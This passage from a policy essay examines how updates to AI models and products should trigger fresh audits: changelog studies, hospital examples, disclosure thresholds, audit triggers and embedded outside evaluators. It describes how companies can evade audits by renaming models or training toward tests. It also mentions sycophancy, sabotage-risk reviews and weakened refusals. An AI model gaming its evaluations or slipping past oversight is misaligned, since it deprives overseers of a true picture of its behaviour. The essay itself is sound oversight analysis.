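*Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article by the think tank The Future Society, uses this episode to argue for closer scrutiny of updates. Its researchers analysed 143 changelogs (developers' published lists of changes) from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, covering October 2023 to January 2025. By their count, 61.1 per cent of updates could increase systemic risk, while only 4.8 per cent focused on safety and security.

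The first figure depends on a broad idea of what could increase risk. The researchers sorted updates into eight types and linked each type to sources of systemic risk named in the Act and its code of practice. New features, greater capabilities and wider distribution all count as sources of risk. The updates that they think should lead to a comprehensive risk assessment include longer outputs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, web search in Mistral's assistant and the launch of the Gemini app on iPhones. Web search can make a model's answers less safe. An iPhone app exposes more people to the model's existing faults but need not change its answers. The 61.1 per cent therefore measures how often developers announced something new or more widely available, not how often an update made a model more dangerous.

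Neither percentage matches a whole number of changelogs out of 143. For the larger one, 87 changelogs would be 60.8 per cent and 88 would be 61.5. The percentages are probably based on another total, perhaps because one changelog can list several changes. The 4.8 per cent also excludes updates that improved safety along with something else, and any safety work that developers did not announce.

The method's main weakness for an auditor is that it relies on what developers choose to write. OpenAI's April update made the model sycophantic, but the company had intended it to improve the model's personality. A reader of the changelog might well have classed it as a minor performance improvement, for which The Future Society would allow a simplified assessment or none. The study is better evidence of how often models change. According to The Future Society, the leading companies released a handful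 of new models in 2024 but updated them hundreds of times.

### A recalibrated score in a hospital

Even an update that improves a system can cause harm if the people who need to know about it aren't told. In Schnurr's hospital, System A is the recalibrated risk estimator. System B suggests doses of anaesthetic, with more caution for patients whom A rates as high-risk. System C is the ward alarm that depends on A, and System D helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly from C's estimates.

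The recalibration makes A's scores more accurate for elderly people. Suppose C uses tight alarm limits for anyone with a score of at least 10 per cent. A frail 82-year-old who would have scored 12 per cent before the update now scores 9 per cent. The new score may be more accurate, but C's vendor chose the cut-off to suit the old scores. C therefore gives her looser alarm limits, so ward staff may find out later if she deteriorates. D may then suggest moving her to an ordinary bed too soon.

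A's vendor knows about the recalibration, and C's vendor knows where the cut-off is, but perhaps only the hospital knows that the two systems are connected. The vendors have no contract with each other, so Schnurr's narrow reading of Article 25(4) would not oblige A's vendor to tell C's vendor anything. The practical route is for A's vendor to notify the hospital and the hospital to notify the vendors of B and C.

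The hospital needs the old and new scores for the same past patients. A notice saying only that accuracy has improved for elderly patients would be of little use, though true. If 60 out of 1,000 patients cross the 10 per cent line, the hospital knows before the update goes live how many people will get different alarm limits. C's vendor can then replay those patients' records and move the cut-off if the alarms come too late.

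### Update opacity

Staff who use a system also need to know when its behaviour changes. In 2025 the philosopher Joshua Hatherley introduced the term *update opacity* for cases in which experts cannot say why a model now gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. Ferrario and Hatherley describe three ways this can happen: nobody recorded the relevant information, the record is in technical files that a doctor can't reach in time, or the doctor has the record but can't use it because it was written for engineers.

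In one example, a system helps doctors decide whether to treat a stroke patient locally, transfer the patient or wait. After eight months of use, a software upgrade on the hospitals' scanners changes the images, and the provider retrains the model. Overall performance improves slightly, and the system stays within its assessed limits, but it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. Four days later, a junior doctor who doesn't know this makes a wrong decision, and the patient deteriorates. The provider can show that the system complied with its requirements, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff at the start, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change.

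Under the threshold that Ferrario and Hatherley propose, the provider tells users about an update only if the system has moved far enough from its state at deployment:

Δ(**m**(*t*₀), **m**(*t*ᵢ)) > ε

Here **m**(*t*) is the list of the system's measured results at time *t*, *t*₀ is the date of deployment, Δ is a measure of the distance between two such lists, and ε is a threshold that the provider sets. A simple choice for Δ is to add up the absolute differences. Suppose the provider tracks three percentages and sets ε at 5 points:

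| Version | Accuracy | Over-75s transferred | False alarms | Distance from deployment | Disclose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At deployment | 90.0 | 30 | 20.0 | | |
| Update 1 | 90.5 | 32 | 19.5 | 3 | No |
| Update 2 | 91.0 | 40 | 19.0 | 12 | Yes |
| Update 3 | 90.0 | 30 | 20.0 | 0 | No |

The rule correctly singles out update 2, but only because the provider chose to track transfers of patients over 75. Without that column the distance would be 2, and the provider would disclose nothing. The rule also fails for update 3, in the last row. This update returns the system to its original state, so the rule requires no notice, even though transfers of elderly patients fall by 10 points overnight and the staff have become used to the higher rate. Since the rule is meant to protect what users have learned, the provider should also compare each update with the version described in its last notice.

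Ferrario and Hatherley would give each group a different amount of detail. In the stroke case, doctors would see a short banner with the date of the update and a warning that recommendations for patients over 75 may differ. Managers would get a structured summary, and auditors would get the full record. The hospital would also acknowledge each notice, so that an investigator could later check who had received it. An acknowledgement doesn't prove that the recipient understood the notice, so a provider should not escape responsibility for a bad update because a doctor clicked on a banner.

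### Versions, notice and records

**Fixed versions** give the firm the most direct protection, because the model it tested stays in use until the firm decides to change it. A firm that downloads the weights has a fixed version automatically, but one that rents the model depends on the developer to keep old versions running, and the developer will eventually retire them. A fixed version keeps its faults, including security flaws, and becomes less accurate as patients and treatments change. If the developer controls the filters around the model, it can still change them while the model stays fixed.

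**Notice periods** have to cover the combined time that all the parties in the chain need. Suppose a developer gives 60 days' notice before it retires a version. The firm needs 40 days to test the replacement and adapt its product, and the hospital then needs 30 days to check the result with its own protocols, so the notice is 10 days too short. Urgent security fixes can't wait that long, so a contract should let the developer make them at once, provided that it tells customers at the same time and lets them return to the old version if the fix causes worse problems.

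**Change logs** are useful to an auditor if they report results as well as intentions. An entry such as "Improved handling of medical abbreviations" describes what the developer was trying to do. If the log also gives scores on a fixed set of tests before and after the change, including scores that fell, the firm can see where to look. Schnurr adds that any published information should state which versions it covers. Otherwise a firm may rely on last year's test results for a model that has since changed.

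**Lineage records** show what each version came from, who changed it and which tests they ran. For the ward assistant, the record might look like this:

| Version | Made from | Change | Made by | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | | Original training | Developer | Safety audit |
| Model 2 | Model 1 | Fine-tuning on clinicians' answers | Firm | Clinical accuracy |
| Adapter 1 | Model 1 | Style of hospital notes | Vendor | Trial on Model 1 |
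| Assistant 1 | Model 2 and Adapter 1 | Combined into a product | Firm | None |
| Assistant 2 | Assistant 1 | Drug protocols connected | Hospital | None |

The table makes the untested combination in Assistant 1 easy to spot. If the developer finds a fault in Model 1, it can also use the record to trace every version descended from that model and warn the companies responsible.

The record's accuracy depends on what people enter. A digital fingerprint can prove that two files are identical, but changing a single parameter produces a completely different fingerprint, so it can't show that a company has altered and renamed somebody else's model. Anysphere released Composer 2 before disclosing that it had built the model on a Chinese one. A legal duty to name the parent model would deal with honest omissions and give authorities a clear breach to punish when the omission is deliberate.

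A **contract** between the parties can fill much of the notification gap. Orrick advises model providers to require customers to report modifications promptly, supply documentation and allow audits. A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) advises companies to review their supplier agreements in light of the amended Article 25. The hospital should in turn ask the firm to promise notice of each update, the test results for it and a named contact for urgent questions. Schnurr warns that a weaker party may not obtain such terms, and that cooperation may fail after a serious incident, when the parties need it most. Each party then has a reason to say as little as possible, so the contract should settle in advance who hands over which records and how quickly.

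The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees much of the Act, may publish voluntary model terms for agreements with suppliers. The Act contains no duty to tell the original provider about modifications, and the model terms would help small companies most if they added one.

### Trade secrets and too many questions

Suppliers object that such disclosures could expose their trade secrets. Article 25 protects confidential information, and Schnurr says that a supplier may want to keep source code, model weights and even performance figures private. He suggests that the way information is shared should depend on how sensitive it is. A supplier would publish general facts, share test results and procedures under a confidentiality agreement, and show the most sensitive material only to an authority or a trusted third party.

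The last option needs some legal work, because Article 25(4) requires the supplier to help the provider of the high-risk system, not a regulator. The provider may also not learn enough if an authority only confirms that the developer has dealt with a weakness, because the provider's own fine-tuning could have brought it back. A third party could solve this by holding the developer's private test questions, running them on the provider's version and reporting only the failure rate for each kind of risk. The developer would keep its questions secret, and the provider would not have to show the developer its training data.

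Modifiers have secrets too, especially if the original developer sells competing products. But a useful notice can be short. The developer needs to know which version the firm changed, roughly how, and which safety results got worse, but it doesn't need the clinicians' questions and answers.

The other objection is that answering questions takes a lot of work. If 1,000 customers each send a developer 40 questions, the developer has to write 40,000 answers, and an urgent question about a wrong dose may wait behind routine ones. If 30 of the 40 questions are the same for everybody, the developer can publish those answers once and write only 10,000 individually. Schnurr would also let suppliers refuse requests that are not necessary for a specific legal duty, but would allow broader questions about parts that strongly affect the system's risks. By that standard, the firm could ask a great deal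 about the language model but very little about the software that displays its output.

Notices to original developers could become just as unmanageable. Alibaba's Qwen models have more than 170,000 public derivatives, and if developers received a notice about each, the few important ones would be hard to find. A duty limited to companies that put high-risk systems on the market would exclude nearly all hobby projects and still cover the health-software firm. Other modifiers could report only when their tests show that a change has badly damaged the model's safeguards, so that the developer can warn others planning similar changes.

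## What sets off a fresh audit and how much it must repeat

Even if every company in the chain reports its changes, the health-software firm needs a rule for when to test again. Such a rule depends on a *trigger*, meaning whatever makes a fresh audit due. It can be a described change, a measured shift in behaviour, a set date or an incident. Each trigger misses some problems, and a company that wants to avoid an audit can get around any one of them.

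### A described change

The EU AI Act's rule on substantial modification is a trigger of this kind. The law describes which changes count, and the company compares its planned changes with that description, so the audit can take place before anyone uses the new version.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models has a similar trigger for models with systemic risk. Companies sign the Code voluntarily, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects signatories to need less paperwork to show that they comply with the Act. A signatory gives the AI Office a *model report*, which explains why the model's risks are acceptable. The signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, more computing power per answer and a new way of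 building the model into products. A company making such a change itself must finish a full risk assessment before releasing the change.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to consider whether its earlier safety findings still applied if it released a model's weights or opened the model to fine-tuning. These two changes matter especially to modifiers.

A trigger based on described changes does not require a new audit when the patients change but the software does not, or when the drafters left a change off the list. A company can also evade it by calling an update maintenance or by keeping the product's name. In October 2024 Anthropic released an upgraded model as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same name as its predecessor. The American and British governments' AI safety institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) still tested its biological, cyber and software-development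 abilities and the strength of its safeguards. The changelog study *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* found that updated models scored on average 32.3 per cent higher on mathematical reasoning than at their first release, gains that a rule covering only new names would have missed.

### A measured shift in behaviour

Under one type of trigger, the company runs a fixed set of tests at intervals, and a full audit becomes due if the results move too far from the audited baseline, whatever the cause. This can reveal damage from a change that nobody reported.

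The Code of Practice uses small tests in this way. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, a company runs lighter evaluations at chosen points, then a full assessment before release and another before each update of the model report. Another law firm, Kennedys, notes that the lighter evaluations continue throughout the model's life. Companies choose the points, and the Code suggests defining them by elapsed time, training compute, stage of development, or the users and tools the model has access to.

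Tests detect only the problems they measure. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o, so no threshold could have stopped that update. A company can exploit this weakness by choosing tests it expects to pass or by training on questions like those in the test.

Honest evaluators can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic considered whether AI was speeding up the company's own research enough to be dangerous. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed that section with access to private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

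A rule that makes an audit due when the rate of progress doubles would be hard to apply. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, so a company could defend either answer by choosing its method after seeing the data. The rule should therefore fix the method in advance and specify who decides when the interval includes the threshold. The safer default is to require an audit when the result is unclear.

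### A date

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, sets a time limit on audits. An employer may use an automated tool to screen applicants only if an independent auditor has completed a bias audit of the tool within the past year. The auditor calculates *impact ratios*, which compare each group's selection rate with that of the most-selected group. If a tool shortlists 30 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 24 / 30 = 0.80. The employer must publish a summary of the audit, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

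A yearly deadline triggers an audit even if nobody has noticed a problem or admitted to a change, and an authority can easily check whether it was met. But an employer that replaces the model the day after its audit can use the new one for almost a year without another audit. The city's audit would also miss the problem in the retailer's recruitment system described earlier, because retraining made that system shortlist fewer applicants over 50 and the audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age. An employer can avoid the law altogether by giving the tool's score no more weight than its other criteria, because the city's rules then do not treat the tool as substantially assisting the decision.

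The Code of Practice also requires a signatory to send an updated report for each of its most capable models on the market at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it counts as similarly safe to a model already assessed. The first exception makes sense, though an unchanged model's users and their questions may have changed since the last report.

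AI laboratories have combined dates with other triggers. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 required a comprehensive assessment once a model's "effective compute", a measure that accounts for better training methods, had increased fourfold, or once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The second condition is a rare attempt to count small changes together. In its first framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. In 2026 Anthropic issued risk reports in February and August. METR's review of the August report's section on automated research appeared on 5 November, 113 days after the date of the models it discussed. By then METR had published its pre-release evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

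A company that knows when an audit will happen can postpone a risky update until just after it. Unannounced audits make this harder. In the EU, notified bodies already have to make unannounced visits to manufacturers of many medical devices at least once every five years.

### An incident

An incident can reveal a fault that no list, test or auditor anticipated, but only after something has gone wrong. Suppose a ward asks the assistant 100 dose questions a day, one answer in 2,000 is wrong, and nurses report one wrong answer in ten. On average, the assistant then gives a wrong dose every 20 days, but the firm receives a report only every 200 days, after about ten errors.

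Under the Code of Practice, serious incidents and near misses are grounds for updating a model report, even when they involved a similar model at another company. According to the law firm BCLP, the Code allows two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. These rules would not cover the hospital's supplier, because the Code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and the supplier started from a far smaller model.

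A company can evade this trigger by keeping poor records or by blaming the user. In the heparin case, the hospital could truthfully record that a nurse misread a dose, and nobody would examine the adapter. Incident forms should therefore include a question about whether staff had consulted the assistant. A near miss should count as much as an injury, so that an audit doesn't have to wait until someone is hurt.

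### Using the triggers together

The table shows how each trigger would apply to three events on the ward in the year after an audit. The third event involves no change to the assistant.

| Event | Described change | Monthly tests | Yearly audit | Incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor replaces its adapter | Audit before release | May find damage within a month | May find it up to a year later | After an error |
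| The hospital extends the assistant to the children's ward | Audit only if the rule covers changes of use | Find damage only if they include children's doses | Finds it if the auditor asks who uses the assistant | After an error |
| A drug maker changes the strength of its ampoules | No audit | Miss it, because the stored answers are out of date too | Finds it if the auditor checks the stored answers | After an error |

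No single trigger deals well with all three. Using several is manageable if most of them lead first to a short test. A described change, a poor monthly score or a near miss would each require the firm to rerun part of the audit, and a bad result would make the full audit due. The yearly audit would take place whatever the short tests had found.

### How much to repeat

The European Commission's *Blue Guide* sensibly allows a company that modifies a product to skip repeat tests on aspects the modification does not affect, but the company must be able to show which aspects those are. For an AI system, that means tracing which test results depended on the part that changed.

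*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) offers a method for deciding which parts of an audit to repeat. It describes every result by the system tested, the kinds of case, the working conditions, the outcome measured and the period. A safety argument is then a chain of inferences from one such result to another, for example from a model's benchmark score to the errors that remain after a person has checked its work. An update reopens only the inferences whose system, conditions or assumptions it changes. The company can often keep its task definitions, rules for selecting cases, reference answers, scoring procedure and evidence about unchanged parts. Claims about what the model produces need new evidence whenever the model changes materially.

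Reynolds gives the example of an invented law firm in Ontario whose AI assistant drafts memos that lawyers then check line by line. In a test of 200 questions about termination clauses, 38 drafts contained a serious defect, and one defective memo remained after review. The firm could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of defective memos after review was below 2.35 per cent, which met its limit of 3 per cent. The result did not apply to a later model or a later index of the firm's legal database, because the firm had tested neither.

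Suppose the firm replaces the model, scores new drafts and again finds 38 defects in 200. It might be tempted to keep the old result for its lawyers, who caught 37 out of 38. Reynolds's central argument is that this can fail even if both results are correct, because two well-supported links do not automatically make a well-supported chain. In simplified form, the share of defective memos after review is

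*d*₁*m*₁ + *d*₂*m*₂ + …

where *d* is the share of drafts with each type of defect and *m* is the share of those that the lawyers miss. If the old model mostly invented citations, they were easy to spot. If the new one mostly leaves out relevant cases and the lawyers miss half of these omissions, 19 defective memos remain, or 9.5 per cent. The firm has to test the review again, although its procedure and its lawyers are the same.

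The method depends on someone listing the right links, and Reynolds illustrates it with constructed results rather than results from a real deployment. It is still better than a general claim that an update is minor, because a critic can challenge a specific link.

The Code of Practice allows a broader shortcut. A signatory can treat a model as *similarly safe or safer* than an assessed reference model, one risk at a time. The new model must have no materially different way to cause the harm, score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and have no known difference that could foreseeably raise the risk. The signatory may then skip independent outside evaluators. This works well when the danger lies in a model's abilities. But a fine-tune that weakens refusals without changing abilities could pass the benchmark condition, and a company that never tested the model's refusals could say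 it knows of no difference that would raise the risk.

An audit can also state in advance which future models its conclusions cover. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its assessment of two Claude models would also hold for future models within a specified scope. When Anthropic revised a later report, METR (2026) issued an updated review and promised another update if the public version of the report contained changes that materially affected its opinion. An appendix listed the differences from METR's first review, so readers could see which conclusions had changed without comparing the two reviews in full.

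### The ward assistant, test by test

Suppose the firm has now had the complete assistant audited in ten tests, with the adapter and the hospital's protocols in place. The table shows which results would still be valid if the vendor then supplied a new adapter, or if the pharmacy replaced the whole document store.

| What the audit tested | After a new adapter | After new documents |
|---|---|---|
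| Refusal of dangerous requests, in each language used on the ward | Rerun | Rerun with the new documents connected |
| Correct doses | Rerun | Rerun with new reference answers |
| Response when protocols conflict or don't cover the question | Rerun | Rerun |
| Equal treatment of similar patients | Rerun | Rerun where protocols changed |
| Whether nurses read the answers correctly | Rerun | Rerun if units or layout changed |
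| Whether staff notice planted errors | Rerun | Try a sample |
| Whether the search finds the right protocol | Keep | Rerun |
| Whether the log records the protocol version | Keep | Short check |
| Who can add or edit documents | Keep | Short check |
| Whether a separate filter blocks hostile questions | Keep | Keep |

Four of the ten results still hold after the new adapter is added, but only one is entirely unaffected by the new documents. The hospital's IT staff would expect the opposite, since they think of the documents as content and the adapter as software. However, several of the checks on the documents are short.

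The refusal tests are on the list even if a pharmacist has approved every protocol, because safe documents can still lead to unsafe answers. The two tests with nurses are on the list for the same reason Reynolds's lawyers had to be tested again. As in the heparin case, an adapter can leave a dose correct but make it easier to misread. New protocols can also make planted errors harder to notice, because experienced nurses have memorized the old doses.

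Some entries depend on how the firm built the product. The earlier test result for the search remains valid with a new adapter only if the search software receives the nurse's question unchanged. In some systems the language model rewrites the question first, so the adapter can change which protocol the search finds. To catch such connections, the firm can rerun a few questions from each test whose result it plans to keep. If the search returns a different protocol for the same question after a change that should not have affected it, the firm has misunderstood its system and should repeat the whole audit.

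### Who does the work and what it costs

Reynolds, too, divides the work by what each party can observe. The developer says which earlier results an update invalidates, and the hospital samples its nurses' questions. He considers a safety argument defective if it depends on a claim that nobody can test. If a supplier will not let the firm freeze a version or find out what has changed, the firm should approve the system for fewer uses.

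For the ward assistant, the firm would run the tests after a new adapter once, for all its customers. The documents differ between hospitals, so each hospital needs its own tests after replacing them. Most of the cost is clinicians' time. If two clinicians each spend three minutes on each of 500 dose answers, one rerun takes 50 hours. With 20 hospitals that replace documents every quarter, the total is

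20 × 4 × 50 = 4,000 hours a year

or roughly two and a half full-time clinicians. If only a tenth of the protocols change each time, the clinicians can check the 50 answers that depend on them and another 50 chosen at random from the rest. That takes 10 hours instead of 50, or 800 hours a year in total. The random answers matter because a new document can push an old one out of the search results.

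Someone other than the manager whose launch the audit would delay should also decide whether a trigger applies. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes the Code's four roles for large developers: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The Code also requires companies to give people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. A small firm could combine some of the roles but should keep assurance separate from product development.

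Outside evaluations of the most advanced models take much more work. METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people working full time for just over eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research announced that it would place six people at OpenAI for four months, or about two years of one person's work. Few modifiers could pay for that. METR took no payment from Anthropic and relies on donors who committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026.

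### Evaluators who stay

Both projects belong to a new arrangement in which outside evaluators work inside a company for months. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught some recent incidents, including one involving Hugging Face, because those incidents arose much earlier in development. Embedded evaluators can also learn of a change without waiting for the company to announce it.

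Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, describes how the company gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the team has six members, with company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot block METR's reports, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it finds the removals justified.

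The redactions can still be extensive. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers have to trust METR's judgement on those points, which is better than trusting the company's alone.

OpenAI announced a narrower version in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation studies a different subject and gets the access its task requires. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish what employees told it only if OpenAI formally confirms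 the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the work but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than the promise.

Funding is another difficulty. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, with Anthropic paying Accenture directly for its work. Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators may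 see or how they should report, and accepts that it remains responsible for the safety of its models.

All these evaluators work at companies that train frontier models. They may learn a lot about the original model, but they will not see the health-software firm's fine-tuned version running with a vendor's adapter on a hospital's server. As of early December 2026, no modifier appears to have announced a similar arrangement. The nearest equivalent for the ward assistant is in medical-device law, under which a notified body audits many manufacturers at least once a year. Those audits focus on the manufacturer's procedures and records, so they might not rerun the refusal tests.

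Modifiers could share evaluators. A team of six, each working 46 weeks a year, could give 40 firms about seven person-weeks each. That is a quarter of the time METR spent on Anthropic, but a fine-tuned ward assistant is much smaller in scope than a frontier laboratory. New York City already lets employers that use the same hiring tool pool their data for one audit. A shared team would also see many combinations of models, adapters and documents, and could learn which changes most often cause damage. It would need the firms' permission to use one customer's results to warn another.
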